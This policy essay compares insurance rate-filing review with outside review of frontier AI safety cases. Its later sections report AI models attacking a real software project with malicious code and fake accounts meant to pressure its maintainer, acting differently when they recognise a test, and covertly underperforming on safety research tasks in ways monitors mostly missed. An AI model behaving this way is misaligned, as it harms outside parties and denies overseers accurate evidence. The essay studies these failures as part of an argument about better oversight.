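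The case also shows how much a reviewer relies on a company's candor. In 2015 Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the model. Maryland's public record listed the filing as "withdrawn", but a Maryland spokesman said Allstate had withdrawn it only after receiving Maryland's refusal. Louisiana could have learned this from Maryland.

Requiring approval in advance doesn't ensure that a department will ask the right question. The Markup (2022) reported an allegation, made in documents from a later California case, that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers by $1 billion. The parties had just agreed to mediation.

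### Who gets to see the evidence

Outsiders could analyze the Maryland filing because the customer data were public, which is unusual. The NAIC reminds reviewers that many items on its list are probably trade secrets. When The Markup asked why Georgia had found Allstate's filing discriminatory, an official replied that the law required him to protect the data.

States also share confidential information about insurers' models. NAIC (2025), a draft manual, describes a database of technical reports on these models that only regulators can read. A state gains access by signing an agreement that obliges the NAIC to protect confidential material and, if someone demands it through a court, to notify the state and try to resist the demand. The NAIC staff who write the reports don't recommend approval or refusal. They also don't test whether a model's results correlate with unlawful characteristics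 such as race, so a state that wants this tested has to do it itself.

Insurers have mixed feelings about the secrecy. In comments on the manual, NAMIC asked how the NAIC would control access to the database. Allstate asked to see the reports on its own filings and wanted more chances to answer questions early in the review. Both requests are reasonable, because a company can't correct a reviewer's mistake in a report it never sees.

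Sharing secrets among regulators does little for the public, which can read the final rates but often can't check the reasons for approving them.

### What AI developers submit

Frontier AI developers publish documents that serve some of the same purposes as an insurance filing. A system card, usually released with a model, describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and their results. A risk report assesses the dangers from one or more models. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system card roughly corresponds to the filing's data exhibits, and the safety case to the actuary's memorandum.

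Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes something close to a safety case about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. One of its eight numbered claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. In a section on limitations, it acknowledges that the models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

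Numbering the claims lets a reviewer challenge one without disputing the whole report. But the reviewer can't check "very unlikely" the way they can recalculate the confidence interval around 0.704.

Much also depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that a test would catch 80 percent of such models without ever flagging a safe one. After a clean result, the chance falls to 2.2 percent (0.02 / 0.92). A second, independent test that is equally good would reduce it to 0.4 percent. But if every misaligned model that passes the first test also passes the second, for instance because it recognizes both as tests, the second clean result leaves the chance at 2.2 percent. An insurance reviewer can ask for a table of correlations between rating variables, but no AI developer can supply a reliable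 one for the ways its safety tests might fail.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits of safety cases before there is much to audit. Cotra says that companies don't make "structured, standardized claims" that an outsider can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Anthropic's report is more structured than this suggests, but Cotra is right that it follows no common standard. The NAIC's list works partly because every insurer gets roughly the same questions, so a reviewer soon learns what a weak answer looks like.

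### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The NAIC wants an insurer's documentation to let "a qualified third party" judge whether a model suits its purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has been trying to make such judgments about frontier AI. METR began with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. In early 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

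Some of this work resembles a round of objections. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the second of which it received three weeks after the date of the first. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. Under prior approval, an insurer that received such an answer would have to improve its filing or keep its old rates, but Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep using its models.

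METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated October 20, examined the misalignment argument in the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so this is a fair test of what a reviewer can learn from documents. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

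The reviewers accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument. An insurance department might similarly approve a 3.9 percent rate increase as about right while rejecting the actuary's method, but it would have little reason to trust that method the following year. The same applies here, because a conclusion that depends on models' limited abilities becomes weaker as models improve.

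Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought that the company's monitoring of its models, which mattered to the verdict, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some of this material may have been dangerous to publish, and insurers also file confidential attachments, but a state official who can refuse the rate reads those. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but an insurer has no such right over a department's decision.

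The terms were better for METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the missing material was important to the findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. The second finding is closer to an insurance objection, because the company had set a threshold and the reviewer could dispute whether the models had crossed it.

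Asking for underlying records can also reveal things the company doesn't know. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity, but the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap only in August, while assembling records for METR. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

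Allstate presumably knew what its algorithm would do to customers, while Anthropic seems to have been unaware of the fourth incident. In both cases, a request for records turned up something the company's summary had left out. But no reviewer can read 481 million transcripts. Anthropic used an automated scan to narrow them to 9.2 million and had Claude read those. A reviewer who relies on such a search must either trust a model from the same family as the ones under investigation or repeat part of the search with another tool.

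### Interpretability in place of a factor table

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network, may eventually give reviewers something like a factor table. Researchers can already find parts of a network that respond to a recognizable concept, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the model's behavior changes. This is like checking one rating factor. It can support a particular claim in a safety case, such as that a model was not treating a situation as a test.

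A factor table is useful mainly because it is complete. A reviewer who has read the table and its rules knows that nothing else affects the premium. Researchers can't yet list all the parts of a frontier model that matter and give a rule for combining them. So even if a developer shows that one part of a network associated with deception stayed inactive during a test, the model may still be able to deceive people by some other route.

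Reviewers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This looks more like the NAIC's rational explanation, since it is in ordinary language that a layperson can follow. But an insurance reviewer can compare the explanation with the factor and calculate the premium independently. With an AI model, the written reasoning may leave out an important cause of the action, and the reviewer often has no separate account to check it against.

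This evidence is also getting worse. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Reviewers may therefore have less reasoning to read as models become more capable, and the institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

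## What is a model tested against?

A reviewer who can't follow how a model works can still check whether its predictions come true. For car insurance this is fairly easy, because enough drivers make claims every year to expose a bad model. Checking is much harder when the model predicts losses from a hurricane that might strike once in a century. Insurance regulators have had to decide what to accept in place of a track record, and reviewers of frontier AI face the same decision with even less evidence.

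### Ordinary pricing models

An insurer tests a pricing model on holdout data, often about a quarter of its records. The NAIC's 2022 training gave an example with 67,492 claims for building a model and 22,497 for testing it.

Keeping the holdout data separate matters because a model with many factors can pick up coincidences. Suppose drivers of green cars happened to have few accidents in the records used to build the model. The model may then include a discount for green cars, which will look justified if the insurer checks it against those same records. The advantage will probably disappear in the holdout data.

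Insurers use different names for these data sets, so a reviewer has to ask what the insurer did with each one. If the insurer tried twenty versions of a model on the "holdout" data and filed the best, it used those data in building the model, and the results will look better than they should.

Insurers usually present the results in a lift chart. They sort the cars in the holdout data from the lowest predicted cost to the highest, divide them into equal groups, and compare predicted with actual costs in each group. The table gives invented results for two models tested on the same 50,000 cars. Each group's actual cost differs between the models because each model sorts the cars differently.

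| Group of 10,000 cars | Model A: predicted | Model A: actual | Model B: predicted | Model B: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted cost | $420 | $455 | $250 | $610 |
| Second | $580 | $590 | $480 | $690 |
| Third | $720 | $705 | $700 | $760 |
| Fourth | $900 | $915 | $1,000 | $850 |
| Highest predicted cost | $1,280 | $1,210 | $1,470 | $965 |
| All cars | $780 | $775 | $780 | $775 |

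Both models predict the overall average almost exactly, so a reviewer who checked only the average would see no difference between them. But Model A is much better at separating low-cost drivers from high-cost ones. Its highest group actually cost 2.7 times as much as its lowest. Model B predicted a nearly sixfold difference, but the actual ratio was 1.6, which suggests that it learned a lot of coincidences in its training data.

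Model A's errors are small enough to be due to chance. If the annual claims of a single car have a standard deviation of $4,000, the average for 10,000 cars has a standard error of 4,000 / √10,000 = $40. Model A's largest error is $70, less than two standard errors. Model B's errors of $360 and $505 are far too large to be due to chance.

The NAIC also asks for a lift chart limited to the state where the insurer is filing, because a model can rank drivers well nationally but poorly in that state. Some insurers add a Gini statistic, which summarizes in one number how well a model sorts customers by cost. The NAIC wants this number compared with a benchmark, such as the current rating plan's score. The statistic measures only the order of the predictions, so doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged even though the resulting prices would be far too high.

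### Two definitions of a fair price

The traditional actuarial test for unfair discrimination is whether a price matches expected cost, which claims data can show. Regulators in Colorado and New York also consider whether a model leads to worse outcomes for people of a particular race or another protected group. Suppose a variable based on credit history makes one group pay 10 percent more on average, and that group's claims are also 10 percent higher. The variable passes the traditional test, but in Colorado and New York the price gap is still a reason to investigate.

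Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, and of models built on that data. Roughly, the law forbids a model that correlates with a protected characteristic and disadvantages people with that characteristic by more than the insurer's costs can reasonably explain.

In September 2023 the state's insurance division drafted a numerical test for life insurers. Because insurers rarely know an applicant's race, they would estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates and premiums between racial groups, controlling for characteristics such as age and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5 percent in premiums, they would have to find out which outside data caused it.

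Estimating race makes the threshold less reliable. Suppose two groups of equal size pay premiums that are 7 percent apart, and the estimation method assigns 15 percent of each group to the other. The measured gap shrinks to about 4.9 percent, so the insurer passes the test.

Since November 2023, Colorado has required life insurers to document how they oversee these models. It extended that requirement to auto and health insurers in October 2025, but by then it had still not adopted the numerical test.

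New York's Department of Financial Services set out a three-step assessment in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. An insurer first checks whether an AI system or outside data source has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect. Even with such an explanation, the insurer must look for a less discriminatory method that would serve the same purpose.

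The letter suggests several statistics but sets no passing score. One of them, the adverse impact ratio, divides one group's approval rate by another's, so approval rates of 72 and 90 percent give a ratio of 0.80. Because a circular letter explains how the department interprets existing law, an insurer could dispute that interpretation in court, on much the same grounds NAMIC raised against the NAIC's white paper.

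Two people can accept every number in a rate filing and still disagree about whether the price is fair, so more claims data won't settle their disagreement. A legislature has to choose a standard before a reviewer can test a model against it.

### Simulating disasters

Catastrophe models, which use simulation to estimate losses from rare disasters, have the opposite problem. Nearly everyone agrees that the rate should reflect expected losses, but there are too few past claims to check it against. *US NAIC Summer 2024 National Meeting Highlights* (Hamilton, 2024) summarizes a presentation in which two state regulators contrasted these models with GLMs, which insurers use for frequent and mostly small losses. The regulators said that reviewers of catastrophe models concentrate on data quality and on how insurers apply the model.

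Most catastrophe models are third-party models, which a vendor builds and many insurers use. A hurricane model first simulates thousands of years of storms, with probabilities based on the historical record. For each storm, it calculates the wind speed at every insured building and converts that speed into damage, using engineering studies and past claims. Finally, it applies deductibles and policy limits and adds up what the insurer would pay in each simulated year.

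Averaging the losses over all the imaginary years gives the average annual loss, which goes into the rate. The 1-in-100-year loss is the amount that losses exceed in only 1 percent of those years, and it helps an insurer decide how much money to keep available.

Small changes in the chance of a rare storm can change the rate a lot. Suppose a $300,000 house faces three kinds of hurricane. Each year there is a 5 percent chance of one that does $6,000 of damage, a 1 percent chance of one that does $45,000, and a 0.2 percent chance of one that does $180,000. The average annual loss is

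0.05 × 6,000 + 0.01 × 45,000 + 0.002 × 180,000 = $1,110.

If the chance of the worst storm is really 0.4 percent, the average rises to $1,470, about a third more. Twenty years of records would hardly help tell which rate is right, because the chance of seeing no such storm in that time is 96 percent at the lower rate and 92 percent at the higher one.

### Florida's hurricane commission

Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several Florida insurers in 1992 and showed that their claims histories were a poor guide to losses from a storm of that size. Vendors offered computer models as an alternative, and the state's insurance department rejected some of them. In 1995 the legislature set up a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to judge the models, partly to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". The commission's current rules are in its *Hurricane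 Standards Report of Activities* (2025).

The commission reviews models and leaves the rates to the state's insurance regulator. An insurer can use an accepted model in its rate filing but may not adjust the model to get a different result.

By law, the commission has twelve members, including the state's insurance consumer advocate, its emergency management director, an actuary from an insurance company, and professors of statistics, meteorology and structural engineering. In November 2025, five seats were vacant, including those for meteorology and statistics. The state's chief financial officer fills all five, so one official's delay can leave the commission without much of its expertise.

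The commission also relies on a professional team of outside experts, which had eleven members in 2025, three of them meteorologists. The team examines each model in detail and reports to the commission, which makes the decision.

The 2025 edition contains 38 standards, covering meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations, software and the qualifications of the vendor's staff. Some are numerical. For example, the vendor must simulate enough storms that random variation adds a standard error of less than 2.5 percent to its loss estimates. Others test whether the model behaves sensibly. Vendors run it on imaginary houses that differ in one respect, such as age or number of stories, so that reviewers can see how the losses change. New standards in this edition cover vendors' use of AI, including AI that helps write their software.

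A vendor first submits a document that explains how its model meets each standard. The professional team reads it and sends a letter listing the issues it wants to examine, much as a rate reviewer sends objections. The team then visits the vendor, where it can inspect the code, the data and the trade secrets that the public document leaves out.

The team also supervises live runs of the model. The commission requires this so that a vendor can't recalibrate its model just to produce results the reviewers will like. If the team finds that the model fails a standard, it says so but may not suggest a fix, because it would then have to review its own suggestion.

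A 2005 Florida law exempts vendors' secrets from the state's public records and open meetings rules. At the end of a visit, the reviewers must attest that they have deleted all secret material from their computers. The vendor may strike secrets from the reviewers' report. If the reviewers disagree that a passage is secret, it goes into a sealed envelope, which staff open when the commission holds a closed meeting.

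The commission discusses secrets in private but votes in public. It accepts a model only if a majority approves it on every standard. A vendor whose model fails has 30 days to appeal. If the appeal fails, the vendor has to wait for the next review cycle.

The commission revises its standards every two years. Vendors had until November 1, 2026, to submit models under the 2025 edition. The professional team will visit the vendors between January and April 2027, and the commission will vote between May and July. Any acceptance expires on November 1, 2029.

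### California's wildfire models

California has less experience with this kind of review. It was the only state that did not let insurers set rates with wildfire models, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025). Insurers there based rates on past losses, which could make rates jump after a bad fire and gave no credit for work that made fires less destructive. The department decided to allow the models as part of a plan to bring insurers back to areas they had left.

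Commissioner Ricardo Lara opened the review on January 2, 2025. The department finished reviewing Verisk's model first, as Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025) reported on July 24. By August 1 it had also finished reviewing Karen Clark & Company's model, version 3.0, and Moody's model, version 2.0. The first review ended about 203 days after the process opened, and all three were complete within 211 days. The department describes the process as taking six months, which roughly matches these dates.

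The department used a new procedure called the "Pre-Application Required Information Determination", according to Insurance Journal's *KCC Completes Review of California Wildfire Model* (2025). Its main benefit is that the department examines a model once, before insurers file rates based on it. The department's model advisor led the work and compared each model with a checklist.

The department says the public could participate in the process. But *Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models* (Torres, 2025) reports that the models and their methods were still not public in October 2025. Outsiders could therefore take part without seeing the information they most needed. Florida at least publishes the vendors' final submissions, with trade secrets removed.

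Torres also relays a complaint from Consumer Watchdog about conflicts of interest. Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the car insurer GEICO, is the largest shareholder in Moody's, and the investment firms Vanguard and BlackRock are major shareholders in both Moody's and Verisk. Berkshire's stake is the better reason for concern, because an insurer can use a model that predicts high losses to justify high rates. Vanguard and BlackRock own large stakes in most big American companies, so their holdings are weak evidence of a conflict. A good review would check whether a model overstates losses, whoever owns the vendor.

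Days after the review opened, wildfires devastated parts of Los Angeles. If the vendors had already finished the versions they submitted, they could not have fitted their models to those losses, so the fires offered something close to a holdout test. Even a perfect result would have been only one data point, but more informative than another checklist item.

### Do accepted models predict well?

Nobody has shown that catastrophe models are accurate, at least for the rarest and most expensive disasters. Florida's commission largely acknowledges this. The law requires it to find models that are accurate or reliable, but defines neither word. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and adds that accuracy "cannot necessarily" mean that a model "conforms exactly to known facts".

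That definition is circular, but the standards also require a model to reproduce insurers' losses from past hurricanes without bias. The vendor must use claims from more than two insurers, including Florida's state-backed insurer, Citizens, and cover recent storms such as Irma in 2017 and Ian in 2022. This test would expose a badly wrong model. But vendors also use past claims to build their models, so the test is partly like checking a GLM against the records used to fit it.

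A true holdout test would require the vendor to freeze its model and wait for new hurricanes. The commission's historical record contains 75 Florida landfalls in 125 years, or 0.6 a year, so a vendor that updates its model every two years can expect about one landfall per version. Only three of the 75 were Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the frequency of Category 5 landfalls runs from about once every 14 years to once every 200.

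Comparing models with one another is easier. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association insures coastal property against wind and hail, and its *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives the results of four vendors' models for the same 292,858 buildings. The figures in the table cover hurricanes and severe thunderstorms and assume that storms occur at their long-term average rate.

| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
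|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | $465 million | $7.7 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Moody's (RMS) | $374 million | $6.3 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Impact Forecasting | $323 million | $5.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Cotality | $296 million | $5.4 billion | $13.9 billion |

Verisk's estimate of the average annual loss is 57 percent higher than Cotality's. The gap is 44 percent for the 1-in-100-year loss and 57 percent for the 1-in-1,000-year loss. Florida's commission accepted hurricane models from all four vendors under its previous standards, though the versions used in Texas may differ. So it seems the commission can approve models that give quite different estimates of the same risk.

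Actual losses are unlikely to show soon whether Verisk or Cotality is right. If Verisk is right, the association's annual losses have a standard deviation of about $1.6 billion, because losses are low in most years and very high in a few. The average of n years of losses then has a standard error of $1.6 billion / √n, so it would take about 370 years for the $169 million difference between Verisk and Cotality to equal two standard errors. If Cotality is right, the standard deviation is smaller and about 170 years would be enough. Both figures are rough because hurricane losses don't follow a bell curve, and both apply only if the buildings and the climate stay the same.

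The range may also understate the uncertainty, because the vendors learn from much the same storms and can make the same mistakes. The insurance broker Aon, which supplied the results, warns that the vendors calibrated their models to actual losses with "very sparse data".

People who use these estimates have to act without knowing which is best. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, combines six accepted models in its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026). It ranks them by expected loss and gives them weights of 5, 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent, from lowest to highest. The two middle models get 60 percent of the weight, so a vendor gains little influence by producing an extreme estimate. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from one bad model, but it can't correct an error that all six share.

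Texas similarly sets a legal threshold for its windstorm association, which must have enough money available to cover a 1-in-50-year loss. Legislators relaxed the standard from 1-in-100 in 2025. The models' estimates of that loss, based on the outlook for the next five years, ranged from $3.5 billion to $4.9 billion. The association's board chose $4.3 billion in February, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Board Sets $4.3B as 1-in-50 Probable Maximum Loss* (2026). The estimates are uncertain, but it is clear what the models should estimate, because the legislature decided how much risk the association may run.

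### No agreed level of AI risk

No American law sets a number for how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a frontier AI model to be too dangerous to release. California's SB 53 describes how much harm would count as a catastrophe but sets no limit on its probability. The FRONTIER Act would have a verifier weigh expected benefits against catastrophic risks, but without a common scale, two verifiers could disagree on the same evidence.

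Other safety regulators have set numerical limits. The Federal Aviation Administration expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't directly observe failures that rare, so they estimate their frequency from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can test, and the number of parts that would have to fail together.

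An agreed number for AI would help with failures that are common enough to count. If a model produces no forbidden answers in n independent tests, a reviewer can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, the model could still fail up to a thousand times in a billion requests. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will make, which won't be true of a determined attacker's requests.

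AI reviewers have even less data on catastrophes than hurricane modelers, whose own record is short. Frontier AI has caused few recorded severe losses, and the models have changed so quickly that a loss from three years ago may be little help in predicting the next one. The small number of losses so far is mildly reassuring, but Florida also had decades with few severe hurricanes before Hurricane Andrew.

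Developers and government testers therefore mostly measure what a model can do. They might test whether it can break into a computer network or answer difficult questions about viruses. The executive order of June 2026 also sorts models by capability. These tests are useful because a model that can't do something dangerous probably won't cause that kind of harm. METR relied on this reasoning when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

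Capability is only one part of the risk, though. A hurricane model combines how often storms arrive, how strong they are and how well buildings withstand them. An estimate of the risk from AI misuse would similarly need to combine how many people will attempt an attack, how often the model's help will make the difference between failure and success, how often safeguards will fail, and how much damage a successful attack will do. A capability test mainly helps estimate how often the model's help will make that difference.

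Suppose reviewers agree about the damage, but plausible estimates of each of the other three quantities vary tenfold. Their estimates of the total risk could then differ by a factor of 1,000. The Texas models differ by a factor of less than two, and even that matters to the people who pay for insurance. For now, an AI reviewer could more defensibly require a developer to pass specific tests than to prove that the overall risk is below a set limit.

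### Models that react to being tested

Florida's supervised runs of hurricane models guard against vendors who might adjust a model for the reviewers. Reviewers of frontier AI also have to worry that the model itself will behave differently during a test. A GLM does not raise this concern, because it gives the same price to the same driver whether or not a regulator is watching.

Britain's AI Security Institute found signs of this problem while studying a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they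 were being tested.

The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models are safer, that they are better at recognizing tests, or both. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attacks 2 percent of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, reviewers will see an attack rate of 5.6 percent. If it mistakes 10 percent of real situations for tests, its attack rate in actual use will be 18.2 percent. The rate reviewers see would then be less than a third of the real one, even if the developer did nothing dishonest.

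Making a test more realistic should help, but may not be enough. When the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. Yet when the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A reviewer who relied on such answers would have learned little about how the model would act.

A model can also do worse on a test than it is able to. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16 percent on matched tasks described as research into making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

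OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. It thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. This helps explain the behavior but doesn't make the score more useful. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that completed at least 15 percent of such tasks, Astra would need them under only one of the two descriptions.

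The study suggests that a reviewer could ask a developer to run the same capability test under several descriptions and report all the scores. A large gap between them would show that the lowest score isn't a reliable limit on what the model can do. The comparison would miss a model that underperformed equally under every description.

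## Can reviewers keep up with the filings?

Every extra test or question takes a reviewer's time, and insurance departments have been short of reviewers for several years. A legislature can require careful review without paying for the people to do it. Filings then wait longer, or reviewers examine them less closely.

### Fewer reviewers and more filings

Gennady Stolyarov, the lead property and casualty actuary at Nevada's insurance division, recalls that in the 2010s the division could study many filings in depth and even suggest improvements. In Actuarial Review's *The Search for the Rate Filing Fast Lane* (2024), he explains why that changed. Better technology let companies that used to file every two or three years file annually. Auto insurers then filed again because people drove much less during the pandemic. When inflation raised the cost of claims, many insurers began filing two,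 three or four times a year and asking for larger increases. Meanwhile, the division lost many experienced employees in the wave of resignations after the pandemic.

Frequent filings are also harder to judge. When an insurer filed every few years, Stolyarov's staff could see what the last rate change had done before considering the next. If an insurer files every few months, many of its customers haven't yet renewed at the last rate, so a reviewer has to infer that rate's effect.

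Departments can't easily replace the people they lose. Scott Fischer, a former chief insurance regulator of New York who now works for the insurer Lemonade, told Actuarial Review that many employers compete for the same people, and called the result a "staffing crisis". New employees also need time to learn a department's history and precedents. States without their own actuary can hire consultants, but this adds steps to the review, according to a 2026 opinion piece in PropertyCasualty360 by Sean Halverson of Guidewire, an insurance software company. A Connecticut regulator said at a November 2025 meeting that some states catch problems in filings while others lack the manpower, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025).

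Much of the delay comes from repeated rounds of objections. Dorothy Andrews, a behavioral scientist at the NAIC, says some filings go through six or seven rounds, with a month or two between them, so approval can take up to a year. If both sides settled everything in the first round, approval would take a month or two.

Insurers could avoid some of these rounds. The consulting firm Milliman used language models to sort recent objections in SERFF by topic, and found that many were about insurers not following instructions, checklists and guidelines. Many others depended on a particular state's laws and customs. Stolyarov suspects that insurers save work by sending the same package to every state.

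Other rounds are worth the time. Pennsylvania's reviewers often see insurers put customers in an "unknown" group, with its own rating factor, because a data vendor returned nothing about them, sometimes only because the vendor's system was down. One insurer's proposed rate for an unknown territory was more than 1,000 percent higher than the rate for a known one. The insurer removed it only after the department had raised the issue three times.

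### Why a busy department is so slow

Waiting times can grow much faster than the number of filings. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a filing's arrival to the end of its review is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews the department can complete in a month if it is always busy, and λ is the average number of filings that arrive in a month. The table shows the results for a department that can complete ten.

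| Filings per month | Average time in the department | Average number in the department | Chance of taking over one month | Chance of taking over two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 | 1% | Under 1% |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 | 14% | 2% |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 37% | 14% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 61% | 37% |

If filings rise from 8 a month to 9.5, a department has only 19 percent more work, but the average filing stays there four times as long. At 8 filings a month, the department is idle a fifth of the time, so it can catch up after a busy week. At 9.5 it has almost no slack, and at 10 or more the backlog keeps growing.

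The formula assumes that filings arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate. It also assumes that one team reviews them one at a time, in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Real waits can be longer, because insurers tend to file at the same time when costs rise, or shorter, because reviewers can hurry or let simple filings go first. The table is therefore better evidence of how waits grow than of how long they are in any particular state.

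It also shows that, with 9.5 filings a month and a deemer period of about a month, the short-staffed department would miss the deadline on 61 percent of filings unless it changed how it worked. It could let those rates take effect unread, disapprove them, ask for waivers or read every filing less carefully.

Repeated objections add a lot of delay because each answer from an insurer returns to the queue as another review. Suppose three filings arrive each month and each needs an average of three rounds. The department then has nine reviews a month, each round takes an average of one month, and a filing spends three months with the department, not counting the insurer's time to answer. If better first submissions reduced the average to two rounds, the department would have six reviews a month, each round would take a quarter of a month, and a filing would spend half a month with the department.

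### The NAIC's shared reviewers

The NAIC set up a shared team in 2019 to help states review predictive models. States can send the team a model for free and get back a technical report, which also goes into the confidential database. In 2024 Andrews estimated that more than half of the states used the service. According to the NAIC's August 2025 draft of the team's manual, states often sign up as a precaution, for example in case their expert on models resigns.

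The database matters because insurers often file the same model in many states. Before requesting a review, a regulator is supposed to check whether the database already has a report on the model. States can also upload their own reviews, and the NAIC emails them a list of new reports each month. Andrews thinks state reviewers also learn from the reports how to ask better questions without the team's help.

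The team makes no recommendations, but a consulting firm told a webinar audience that the team had accepted its model. Christian Citarella of New Hampshire, who chairs the NAIC task force in charge of the manual, corrected this in December 2025. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026), he said that the team does not "accept, approve, or endorse" models, and that two regulators may read the same report and decide differently because their laws differ. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) calls the team's reports "working papers".

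This arrangement is legally right because the NAIC has no power to approve rates, but it limits how much work the team can save the states. Each state still has to read the report, apply its own law and make a decision. At the December meeting, an Indiana regulator asked whether the team alerts states when it finds a fundamental flaw. Andrews replied that the team documents every issue in its report and posts the report to the database. A regulator who doesn't open the report might never learn of the flaw.

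Because the service is free, the NAIC has to limit demand in other ways. The August 2025 draft sets these rules:

- The team accepts no more than two models a month from any state for a first review.
- It concentrates on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states. A smaller company's model may qualify if, for example, it uses an innovative method.
- It keeps at least four places open each month for states that must answer a filing within a limited time, often 30 days.
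- It gives priority to states that have made fewer requests in the past six months.
- For each model, it reserves two more places for reviewing the insurer's answers to objections, and it aims to finish those reviews within 30 days.

A small group of regulators revised the manual in early October after reading comments from insurers and states. The task force adopted it on November 4, 2025, with one abstention and no votes against. The minutes link to the August draft and don't list the later changes, so the adopted limits may differ from those in the draft.

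The limit of two models a month per state would not be enough by itself. If 26 states each sent two, the team would receive 52 in a month, almost as many as the 60 in its tally for 2021–22. The team also relies on the other rules and on states sending fewer models than the limit allows. It reserves three places for each model, so it seems to expect most reviews to end after two rounds of answers. The six-round filings that Andrews described would need more than three places.

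Under the draft, states should also collect everything on the NAIC's checklist before they send a model, to prevent unnecessary rounds. The NAIC expects this to save one report per filing. Within two business days, the team tells the state when it could finish, and the state can withdraw the request if that is too late.

### What insurers object to

APCIA, the insurers' trade group, told the NAIC that a company's size is a poor guide to its model's risk. Large insurers can afford skilled modelers, while small insurers may use models they lack the resources to check. APCIA suggested choosing companies partly by their rate of customer complaints, or by a grade for how well they manage their models.

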